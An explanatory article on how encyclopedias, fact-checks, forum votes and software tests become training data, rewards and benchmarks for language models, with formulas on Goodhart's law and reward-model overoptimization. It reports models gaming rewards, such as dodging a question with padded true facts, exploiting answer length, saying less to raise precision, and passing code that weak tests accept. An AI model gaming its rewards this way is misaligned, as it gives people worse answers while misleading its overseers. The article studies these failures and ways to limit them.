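# What happens to encyclopedias, fact-checks, leaderboards and other human-made records when AI is trained or graded on them

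## Materials made for readers and their use as rewards

In Community Notes, a program on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X gives a note "Helpful status" and shows it to all users only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025 X has also accepted notes from AI systems. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, which their own team at X's parent company runs. It relies partly on a version of the chatbot Grok that the company trained further on records of what people had found helpful, so that it would write more notes of that kind. The ratings that volunteers made to help people reading X are therefore now also used to train a model. In June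 2026 the system wrote 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status.

Many other records have gained a second use like this. Here, an *artifact* is any record or tool that people made for other people to use, such as an encyclopedia, a fact-check, a suite of software tests, a forum answer or a set of ratings. Its *maintainers* are the volunteers or staff who write, check and repair it. AI developers now train models on artifacts and grade models with them, which creates new ways to profit from an artifact's flaws. Training can teach a model to exploit a flaw without anyone intending it. A developer who wants a high score can exploit one, and an outsider who wants chatbots to repeat a claim can add one.

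### How a language model learns from text and from rewards

A language model is a large network of numerical settings, or weights. In *pretraining*, developers have it predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

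Most developers do not disclose their training data. The Allen Institute for AI published all of it for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists web pages, scientific papers, program code and mathematical texts, close to six trillion tokens in all. The list also includes the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia as they stood in March 2023. This copy of Wikipedia is a *frozen snapshot*, which means that later edits to the site do not change it.

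Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. Developers improve its answers in post-training, partly by showing it good answers to copy and partly by *reinforcement learning*, where it has no answer to copy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for software developers, describes reinforcement learning as a cycle. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a *grader* gives each one a numerical score, the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with the next prompt.

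Almost anything that returns a number can serve as a grader. The types that OpenAI offers include an exact text match, a measure of text similarity, a short program, and a second model that marks the answer. In the guide's worked example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from an exact match on the verdict (yes, no, or needs review), and half from another model's mark for the explanation, between 0 and 1. An answer with the right verdict and an explanation marked 0.75 gets a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. Training adjusts the model using only this score. If a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning, training reinforces both, so OpenAI tells developers to make their tasks "guess-proof".

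When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, developers have good reason to let the program do the grading. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, recommends making tasks checkable in this way whenever possible. Qualities such as open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked by a program, so developers collect human judgments, often as preference pairs (two answers, one marked better), and train a *reward model* to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward. The book warns that a reward model is only an approximation and that training can exploit its flaws. A test program can have flaws too, since it checks only what its programmer thought to check.

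### Four uses of an artifact

Wikipedia plays every role that matters here, so it is a convenient place to tell the roles apart.

The oldest use of these materials is as *text to imitate*. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, point to BERT, a 2018 language model that drew most of its training text from English Wikipedia. Developers of far larger models still often give Wikipedia extra weight in training.

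Wikipedia can also supply a *reward*, through a grader that checks a model's claims against it. FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, splits a long answer into single claims and looks for evidence for each one. Johnson and colleagues note that it takes its material purely from English Wikipedia. FActScore began as a way to evaluate models, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that used such scores to sort answers into preference pairs for training. A reward's *reward source* is the artifact or group of people it derives from.

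A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many are built from Wikipedia, including SQuAD, a set of questions and answers, and FEVER, a set of claims to check against a source. But the text that models were pretrained on also contains many of these datasets, as Johnson and colleagues point out. This is called *contamination*, and it can let a model score well without being able to do the task, because the model has already seen the answers. FreshWiki, a benchmark for writing encyclopedia articles, was designed to avoid this problem by using articles written mostly after a cut-off date.

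Lastly, a model can *look up* Wikipedia when it answers, which doesn't change its weights. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the sources behind two AI search products with ordinary Google results, and Wikipedia was the most cited domain in all of them. It appeared for 49% of queries in Search GPT and 28% in Google's AI Overviews, versus 81% in the ordinary results.

### Which uses optimize against the artifact

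Optimizing against an artifact means searching for whatever scores well on it, good or bad. In pretraining, a model imitates the artifact instead. It gets its best score by predicting a Wikipedia article word for word, mistakes included, so although it can learn the article's errors, it can't raise its score by finding errors to exploit.

Training on a reward works very differently from imitation. The model produces many answers, and training reinforces those that score higher, including any that do so through a flaw in the grader or in the reward source, even if nobody intends this. A rare mistake hardly matters in imitation, where it is one sentence among trillions of words, but under a reward, a single sample that happens to hit the mistake can be enough for training to start amplifying it.

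People do much of the optimizing for benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues used benchmark scores to choose the mixture of training data for Olmo 3. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture of the same sources, and scored them all on a suite of tasks. They fitted formulas to the results to predict performance from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The mixture they chose for web text leaned heavily toward science, mathematics and software. It raised the average score, though scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks. When the team used a suite that emphasized coding or mathematics instead, the mixture shifted to favor that skill. This isn't cheating, and the team screened evaluation questions out of its later training data, but benchmark scores had shaped the model well before reinforcement learning began.

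A score used as a benchmark can also easily become a reward. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that researchers design evaluation metrics as *proxies*, or measurable stand-ins, for human judgment, and that a reward function must also be such a proxy.

When a model only looks pages up, people outside the laboratory do the optimizing. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 396,188 citations from the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and examined which page features are associated with being cited. Some of those features, such as a block of frequently asked questions or a summary box, are there because consultants and guides recommend them for "AI visibility". The three products behaved very differently. ChatGPT mostly cited the websites of the companies in question, while 83% of the pages that Gemini cited were on third-party sites, with Reddit alone at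 13%. A company that wants Gemini to describe it favorably therefore has some reason to work on Reddit threads as well as its own pages.

The uses also differ in timing and in how much work they require from maintainers. A chatbot that opens the live Wikipedia page this afternoon can read an edit made today, but the edit won't be in the March 2023 copy that Olmo 3 was trained on. Developers can copy a snapshot once without taking up the editors' time, whereas a reward that depends on fresh ratings needs volunteers to keep rating for as long as it runs.

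### Why people could rely on these records

These records have always contained errors, and their maintainers work hard to limit them. Johnson and colleagues describe how Wikipedia's editors follow rules that require them to represent viewpoints fairly, cite sources, and draw no conclusions beyond what those sources support. The editors also patrol recent edits for vandalism and keep a public list of sources whose reliability people often question. For Community Notes, Miller and colleagues cite an outside study from 2024 that examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate.

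The errors that maintainers missed were mostly accidents. An editor misread a date, or a volunteer rated in a hurry, and mistakes like these don't lean in one direction and rarely help anyone in particular. Some people did game the records, which is why Wikipedia needs patrols, but they usually gained little. A reader who comes across an odd sentence with no source can also ignore it or check elsewhere, while a grader still gives full marks unless its developer has built in a check for that specific oddity.

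*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. Chen and colleagues at Meta ran into a clear example when they wanted a model that makes fewer false statements in long answers. The obvious reward was factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker can confirm. Precision is a sensible measure, but as a reward it favors saying very little. An answer with one correct claim scores 100%, and an answer with fifty claims and five mistakes scores 90%, although most readers would learn far more from the second.

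Counting the correct facts as well fixes this problem but creates another. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered to talk about immigration law instead, and then listed many correct facts about it. The answer scored well because it was detailed and precise, but anyone who had asked the question would have given up on it within seconds.

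The team's remedy was a reward with three parts. For an answer with T claims, of which the checker confirms F, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. B is 1 if another model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise, which is meant to catch replies that stray from the question. The constants λ and μ set the weights. Training on this reward lowered the model's rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and its answers contained 23% more factual statements with no loss of overall helpfulness. The final accuracy scores came from the original, slower version of the checker used in training, so they aren't fully independent evidence.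 Even so, the result suggests that careful design can counter the tendency Goodhart's law describes, at least for a while.

### Signal, artifact and maintainers

The Leon Wildes answer spoiled a training signal and nothing else. No web page changed because of it, and nobody who writes about immigration law lost any work. In other cases the damage falls elsewhere, so each artifact calls for three separate questions:

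- What happened to the signal? Does a higher score still go with better output?
- What happened to the artifact? Did people or machines alter it, flood it or abandon it?
- What happened to the maintainers, meaning their numbers, their workload and their reasons for carrying on?

Community Notes shows why one answer won't do for all of these. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the volunteers' ratings as a reward in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, and listed what might go wrong. Models might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style. Human writers might lose interest once machines produce most of the notes, and raters might face more notes than they can handle. Members of X's own Community Notes team co-wrote the paper, so some of these concerns come from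 people who work on the program. They are still predictions, and each needs its own evidence.

Evidence about maintainers is especially easy to misread because volunteers leave for many reasons. The news outlet Indicator reported that Community Notes was losing monthly active authors and that a shrinking share of newcomers wrote a second note. One explanation it explored, unrelated to AI training, is that people may keep writing when X publishes their notes, but X publishes few of them. Miller and colleagues found that only about one in ten human-written notes reaches Helpful status, even after excluding most of those with too few ratings to judge.

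AI may have contributed too. Indicator also described a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that projected participation forward from the three months before Grok became available on X. Note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection, though three months is a short baseline. If the finding holds, the likely reason is that people could now ask a chatbot whether a post was true, which would have drawn them away even if no model had been trained on the ratings.

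Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. Any work that professional fact-checkers lost through that decision would appear on a chart as a decline during the years when chatbots spread, and readers couldn't separate the effects of the two from the chart alone.

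## Turning votes, reverts, verdicts and tests into rewards

To turn a forum vote into a reward, a developer collects the vote, decides what judgment it expresses, converts that judgment into a number and trains a model on the number. Developers follow much the same steps for reverted edits, fact-checkers' verdicts and software tests. Many seemingly minor choices along the way, such as how to round a score or which parts of a page to strip out, determine what the reward measures.

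### Votes and reverts as preference pairs

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early large-scale example. The researchers wanted reward models that could learn from a small number of human judgments, because good judgments are expensive. After ordinary pretraining, they added a stage in which a reward model learned to rank millions of pairs of texts from public websites. They then trained it on a small set of comparisons for the target task.

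Most of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Users there vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The team gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. An answer with 7 upvotes scored 3, while answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both scored 7 because the scores were rounded. Acceptance added a point, so an accepted answer with 3 upvotes scored 2 + 1 = 3, the same as an unaccepted answer with 7. The team then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one "better", which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

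Pairing answers to the same question removes the distortion caused by some sites having more voters than others. In a sample that *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) drew from these sites, the average answer had 9.5 upvotes on Stack Overflow, the programming site, and 5.1 on the mathematics site. This is probably because Stack Overflow has more voters, not because its answers are twice as good. But pairing doesn't correct for timing, since an answer posted a year before its rival has had an extra year to collect votes.

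The team used a simpler rule for Reddit, a discussion site. They took pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment and preferred the thread whose last comment had more upvotes. They used only hand-picked forums that they believed had the best data, and collected 1.1 million pairs.

Wikipedia has no votes on its text, but it publishes the full history of every page, and editors often attach a short note explaining a change. The team searched for edits whose notes mentioned reverting suspected vandalism. They collected 1.4 million pairs, each with the restored section as the better text and the vandalized section as the worse. Before training, they removed hyperlinks, citations and tables. A model could still learn from these pairs that a joke in the middle of a biography is bad, but if a vandal had only swapped a good source for a bad one, the two versions would be identical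 after the cleaning.

### From a pair to a number

The reward model reads a text and outputs a single number, r. To train it, Askell and colleagues used a loss, a quantity that training pushes down, for each pair:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

Suppose the model gives the better answer a score of 1.2 and the worse one 0.2. The difference in the exponent is −1, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. These scores imply a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73%, that people prefer the better answer, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training would then push the better answer's score up and the worse one's down nearly three times as hard as when the order is right.

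The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula doesn't use the size of the gap in votes, so a pair with 7 upvotes against 3 counts as much as a pair with 500 against 3.

The team got better results by discarding even more information, replacing each ranked pair with two separate judgments: that the first text is good and that the second is bad. Reward models first trained on this cruder data did about 5% better on new tasks after further training on 500 pairs, and 2% better after 5,000. The team suggests that a new task often calls for a different ranking, so a model that has learned a detailed ranking from Stack Exchange must first unlearn it.

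With this extra stage, models above roughly a billion parameters (adjustable weights) needed fewer examples to learn to judge summaries, everyday common sense and ethical questions. Training on the pairwise loss carried over to other tasks only when the team also trained the model to predict the next token in the better texts. They guess that a model trained only on pairs picks up trivial features, such as length.

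Askell and colleagues tested their models as judges and left using the scores as rewards for later. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, took that step in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, refined them on other preference data and used them in reinforcement learning. Scores on Alibaba's internal evaluations were 4% to 8% higher than with training that skipped the forum votes.

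They had chosen Stack Exchange by experiment. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while models trained on the same number from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0 and 69.0. A model trained only on the mathematics site still scored 83.3, although most of the test isn't about mathematics. This suggests that forum votes contain a good deal of information about quality in general.

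They also let a model use answer length as a shortcut. Early in training, the model picked the answer people had preferred 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one, where guessing would give 50%. More data slowly closed the gap, and larger models relied less on length. With more data, the models also kept getting better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, but their agreement with subjective human judgments did not improve, perhaps because people disagree about matters like how long an answer should be.

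### Checking claims against Wikipedia

A vote shows which text people liked. An encyclopedia can supply a different judgment, whether a particular claim appears in it. This is the idea behind FActScore's claim-by-claim checks. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define the score of an answer as

score = claims that the knowledge source supports / all claims in the answer

and average it over every prompt that the model didn't decline to answer. They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, then paid freelancers to split each biography into claims (26 to 41 of them, on average, depending on the chatbot) and look each one up. ChatGPT, as it was then, scored 58%.

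The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there.

They don't hold perfectly. The team examined 30 claims by the search product Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case Wikipedia was inconsistent, with a table listing one award for the film *Kick* and a sentence elsewhere claiming several. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page. Zamfir Arbore's work for *Românul*, for example, is mentioned on the page about *Românul* rather than his own. The team judged seven others false after reading a whole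 page, often because the page would have mentioned them if they were true. "Unsupported" can therefore mean false, missing from Wikipedia, or just hard to find there.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team built an automatic checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim against them. For each of the three chatbots, some version of the checker came within two percentage points of the human score, which is an average over many claims. The version that used ChatGPT as the judge was better on individual claims than one built on the smaller model LLaMA, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which inflated the overall score. The LLaMA version's mistakes roughly canceled out. That is fine for ranking chatbots, but a reward goes to one answer at a time, so a mistake reinforces the wrong answer even if an opposite mistake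 elsewhere balances the average.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned the score into training data anyway, and it worked well. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored them all with FActScore. In each of the 45 possible pairs per person, the biography with the higher score became the preferred answer. This gave up to 13,320 preference pairs without anyone reading a biography. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to favor the preferred answers without building a separate reward model.

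A model fine-tuned from the open model Llama 2 wrote biographies with an average of 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 incorrect ones, compared with 19.0 and 6.4 for Llama 2's ordinary chat version. The share of claims that were wrong was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

To see whether the model had only learned to score well with the automatic checker, the team hired people to count errors in the output of an older model, Llama 1, before and after the same training. On biographies, accuracy by their count rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as FActScore did. On medical questions it rose by 18 points while FActScore rose by 27, so some of the FActScore gain may have been specific to the checker. The people worked from the same Wikipedia articles as the checker, so their counts could reveal the checker's mistakes but not Wikipedia's. GPT-4 judged the newly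 trained model's writing less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order.

### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding silence

Tian and colleagues fixed their pairs in advance, so the model could exploit only the weaknesses that turned up in its ten drafts. In *online* reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and each round of training can build on what scored well in the last. The incentive to say less then matters a lot more. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, scores 0.8, while an answer with only five safe claims, all supported, scores 1.0.

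Chen and colleagues at Meta ran into this problem. Their three-part reward added terms for detail and relevance. They checked claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia to cover more topics, and cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds so that the checker could keep up with training. With a small weight on detail (λ = 0.01) and none on relevance, their formula gives the 20-claim answer 0.79 and the five-claim answer 0.85, so the shorter answer still scores higher. Raising λ to 0.1 reverses the order, with 1.05 for the long answer and 1.01 for the short one. The order also reverses if λ stays at 0.01 and the formula adds 0.1 for relevance, provided the judging model prefers the long answer to the original model's and doesn't prefer the short one. The long answer then gets 0.89 and the short one stays at 0.85.

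The team trained a model on each version, with these averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
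| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, but it made the answers less useful because some of the new facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, producing the highest accuracy in the table but also the answers that the judge rated lowest. The relevance term accounted for most of the recovery in usefulness, and the model behind the team's main results omitted the detail term (λ = 0). All of these figures come from automatic judges because the team considered human checking too expensive.

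In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead use a cruder reward. An answer gets 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They argue that without partial credit, a model gains nothing from changes of style that happen to slightly raise a fractional score.

This seems to give the model an even stronger incentive to keep quiet, since one false claim among twenty loses the whole reward and "I don't know" gets full marks. The team limited this effect by penalizing the model more the further it drifted from its original behavior, and by stopping a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The share of false claims in long answers dropped by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared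 with 22.8% under a fractional reward. On short questions it did say "I don't know" more often, and it gave 44% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried a similar all-or-nothing reward and got a much worse result. When they used it on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21% to 41%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. The answers also covered fewer of the points the questions called for, and the coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. For a second model, claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

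The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave zero for any *unsupported* sentence, while Chen, Asai and colleagues gave zero only for a *contradicted* one, so stating a true but obscure fact was far riskier under the first rule. The studies also measured different things, and a model can keep its number of correct claims steady while leaving out the ones the reader wanted.

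The remedy in *From Refuse to Richness* is a checklist for each question. Two language models draft lists of required and optional points, and a third merges them. Required points are worth up to 0.8 of the coverage score, and optional points add up to 0.2 once the answer has covered everything required. The full reward is

0.5 · (1 if every sentence has support, otherwise 0) + 0.4 · coverage + 0.1 · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

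The 20-claim answer still scores lower than the five-claim answer when the two are compared directly. If the long answer covers eight of ten required points and the short one covers two, the long one gets 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.26, or 0.36 with the judge's preference, and the short one gets 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.56. But about four out of five of the original model's answers on the benchmarks contained an unsupported sentence. If the training questions were similar, most comparisons early in training were between two answers that had both missed the first 0.5, so the difference in their scores depended on coverage.

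Trained on this reward, Qwen3-4B gave fully supported answers 27% of the time, with coverage of 0.50 and 24.9 claims per answer. Its answers were more accurate and more complete than the original model's, but rewarding support alone produced fully supported answers 41% of the time. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage to 0.55 but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 10%. Some of the gain in coverage comes from using the same kind of checklist for both the reward and the test. The model's win rate on a separate creative-writing test, which used no checklist, also rose from 21% to 29%.

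Other teams have added their own guards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines an all-or-nothing rule with a penalty for padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a length penalty and the score of a general reward model. By May 2026, the three-part reward and the all-or-nothing one were both standard baselines, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used them that way. The guards work, at least on automatic measures, but nearly all of them are further judgments by language models. Each one makes the reward depend less on anything that people wrote down and checked, and adds another grader that the model can learn to exploit.

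### What each conversion discards

People upvote an answer because it solved their problem, because it made them laugh, or because it was the only one there. Turning upvotes into rewards keeps the count but discards these reasons, along with any comments that explain what is wrong with the answer. (Community Notes ratings go through a similar reduction.) *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* reports that a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored irrelevant answers to related questions above machine-written answers based on relevant evidence. A likely reason is that voters chose only among answers to the question in front of them, so their votes contained almost no information about whether an answer was on topic.

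Turning Wikipedia into rewards leaves out the editors' arguments about the text. Many of these arguments take place on talk pages, the discussion pages attached to articles. Johnson and colleagues point out that the raw text of these pages is public, but that only one-off research datasets exist for them, whereas anyone can download a standard cleaned copy of the articles. A checker like FActScore gives the same credit for matching a sentence that editors argued over for months as for matching one that nobody has reviewed. Askell and colleagues used editors' notes to find reverted vandalism, then trained on the text with and without the vandalism, but left out the notes. Editors' arguments can be used in training, however. Johnson and colleagues describe a dataset of deletion debates in English, German and Turkish that researchers used to train a model to predict an editor's position and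 the policy the editor would cite.

Fact-checkers often qualify their verdicts at length, but a label can include very few of those qualifications. Min and colleagues considered labeling some sentences "partly supported" but rejected the label because annotators might not agree on what it meant. They split sentences into smaller claims instead, which makes sense given that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Splitting can't catch an answer that misleads even though all its claims are true. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but describes how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she got it back and became queen. Because every claim has equal weight, adding her accession would improve the score no more than adding her birthday.

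Programmers write tests to catch the mistakes they expect in their own code, usually so that a later change doesn't break it unnoticed. Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions with tests from public projects, deleted the body of each function, had models write replacements and ran the tests. They paired code that passed with code that failed and labeled the passing code as better. The tests had to run at least half of the original function's lines, but a replacement could still get much of the function's behavior wrong and count as correct. The researchers noted that passing tests is a yes-or-no matter while "code quality seems like a continuum". A maintainer can reject unreadable code even if it passes every test, but the pass-or-fail label doesn't record that objection.

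## Why a reliable record can become an unreliable target

A record that has served readers well for years can fail as a target in two ways. Sometimes the record stays the same, but a search for high scores finds the few errors it always contained, as when a model is rewarded for a wrong program that an old test suite happens to accept. In other cases, people change the record because something they care about now depends on it. For example, a company might plant comments in a Reddit thread so that chatbots will recommend its product, and human readers then see those comments too.

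### Selecting for errors

Suppose a record gives each answer a score S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality and E is an error. Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The scores are then right on average. But if someone picks answers because their scores are high, those scores will be too high on average, since a high score usually reflects both good quality and a positive error.

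The size of the effect follows from a standard fact about normal variables. The expected value of Q at a given score lies on a straight line, and the slope of the line is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Because E is independent of Q, the covariance is just var(Q), and the variance of S is var(Q) + var(E). So

expected quality at score s = s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

Suppose an answer scores 3 and quality has variance 1. If the error variance is also 1, the answer's expected quality is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the error variance is 4, its expected quality is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and the other 2.4 points are expected error.

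A score of 3 is easier to reach when scores are noisy, so it is fairer to compare answers that score equally far above average, say by two standard deviations. With the smaller error, such an answer scores 2.83 and has an expected quality of 1.41. With the larger error, it scores 4.47 and has an expected quality of 0.89. The answer from the noisier record therefore has a higher score but a lower expected quality. This can happen without any cheating, and the same effect inflates the top scores on a leaderboard when a developer tries many models and reports only the best.

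In this model a higher score still means higher expected quality, so optimizing for the score yields less quality than hoped but does no harm. This result depends heavily on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of quality and error with other distributions. If very large errors are common enough (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has), then among the highest-scoring items, a higher score goes with *lower* quality. Upvotes could plausibly behave like this, because an answer that goes viral for a joke can collect far more votes than any difference in quality would earn it.

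### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player. This variant looks the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores in advance.

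*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that underreport wind speeds beyond the limits of their design. Similarly, on a forum where most answers are short, the longer ones might be better and get more votes. A model trained on those votes could then write 3,000 words in reply to a simple question. This is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the ordinary data may contain no sign of it.

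In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades can raise the measure without improving what they have learned. Well-meant interventions can also break the link. If planners use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and build many in one place, the windmills change the wind speeds the model predicted.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, is a reward that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, which led to more cobras than before.

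The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, so they can make a signal unreliable even if the artifact stays the same. The causal and adversarial variants usually involve someone changing the artifact. This division isn't exact, because an adversary can also exploit an existing error, and the variants often occur together.

### Overoptimization of reward models

In a classic OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can push a model toward a fixed reward model's scores before the answers get worse. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and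 tracked the gold model's scores.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

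best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls how fast quality rises at first, and β controls how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives a gain of 0.8 at d = 1, a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, and 0.8 again at d = 4. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise throughout.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The team was surprised that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion.

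Normally distributed errors alone can't produce the downturn, because expected quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized answers drift away from anything in the proxy's training data. Their experiment leaves out an important source of error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas real volunteers and paid raters can prefer answers that only look good.

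### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in several other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on rubrics, written lists of criteria that a model checks one by one. After training on medical questions, a model's gold score on a different medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

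Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, they prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

More optimization helps only until K, the amount of optimization, reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data. The benefit of more data grows with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The researchers tested the data half of this rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while M itself explained only 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results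 clearly show slow growth but don't establish its exact form. The researchers picked or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a model on the reward, so the rule still needs to be tested in training.

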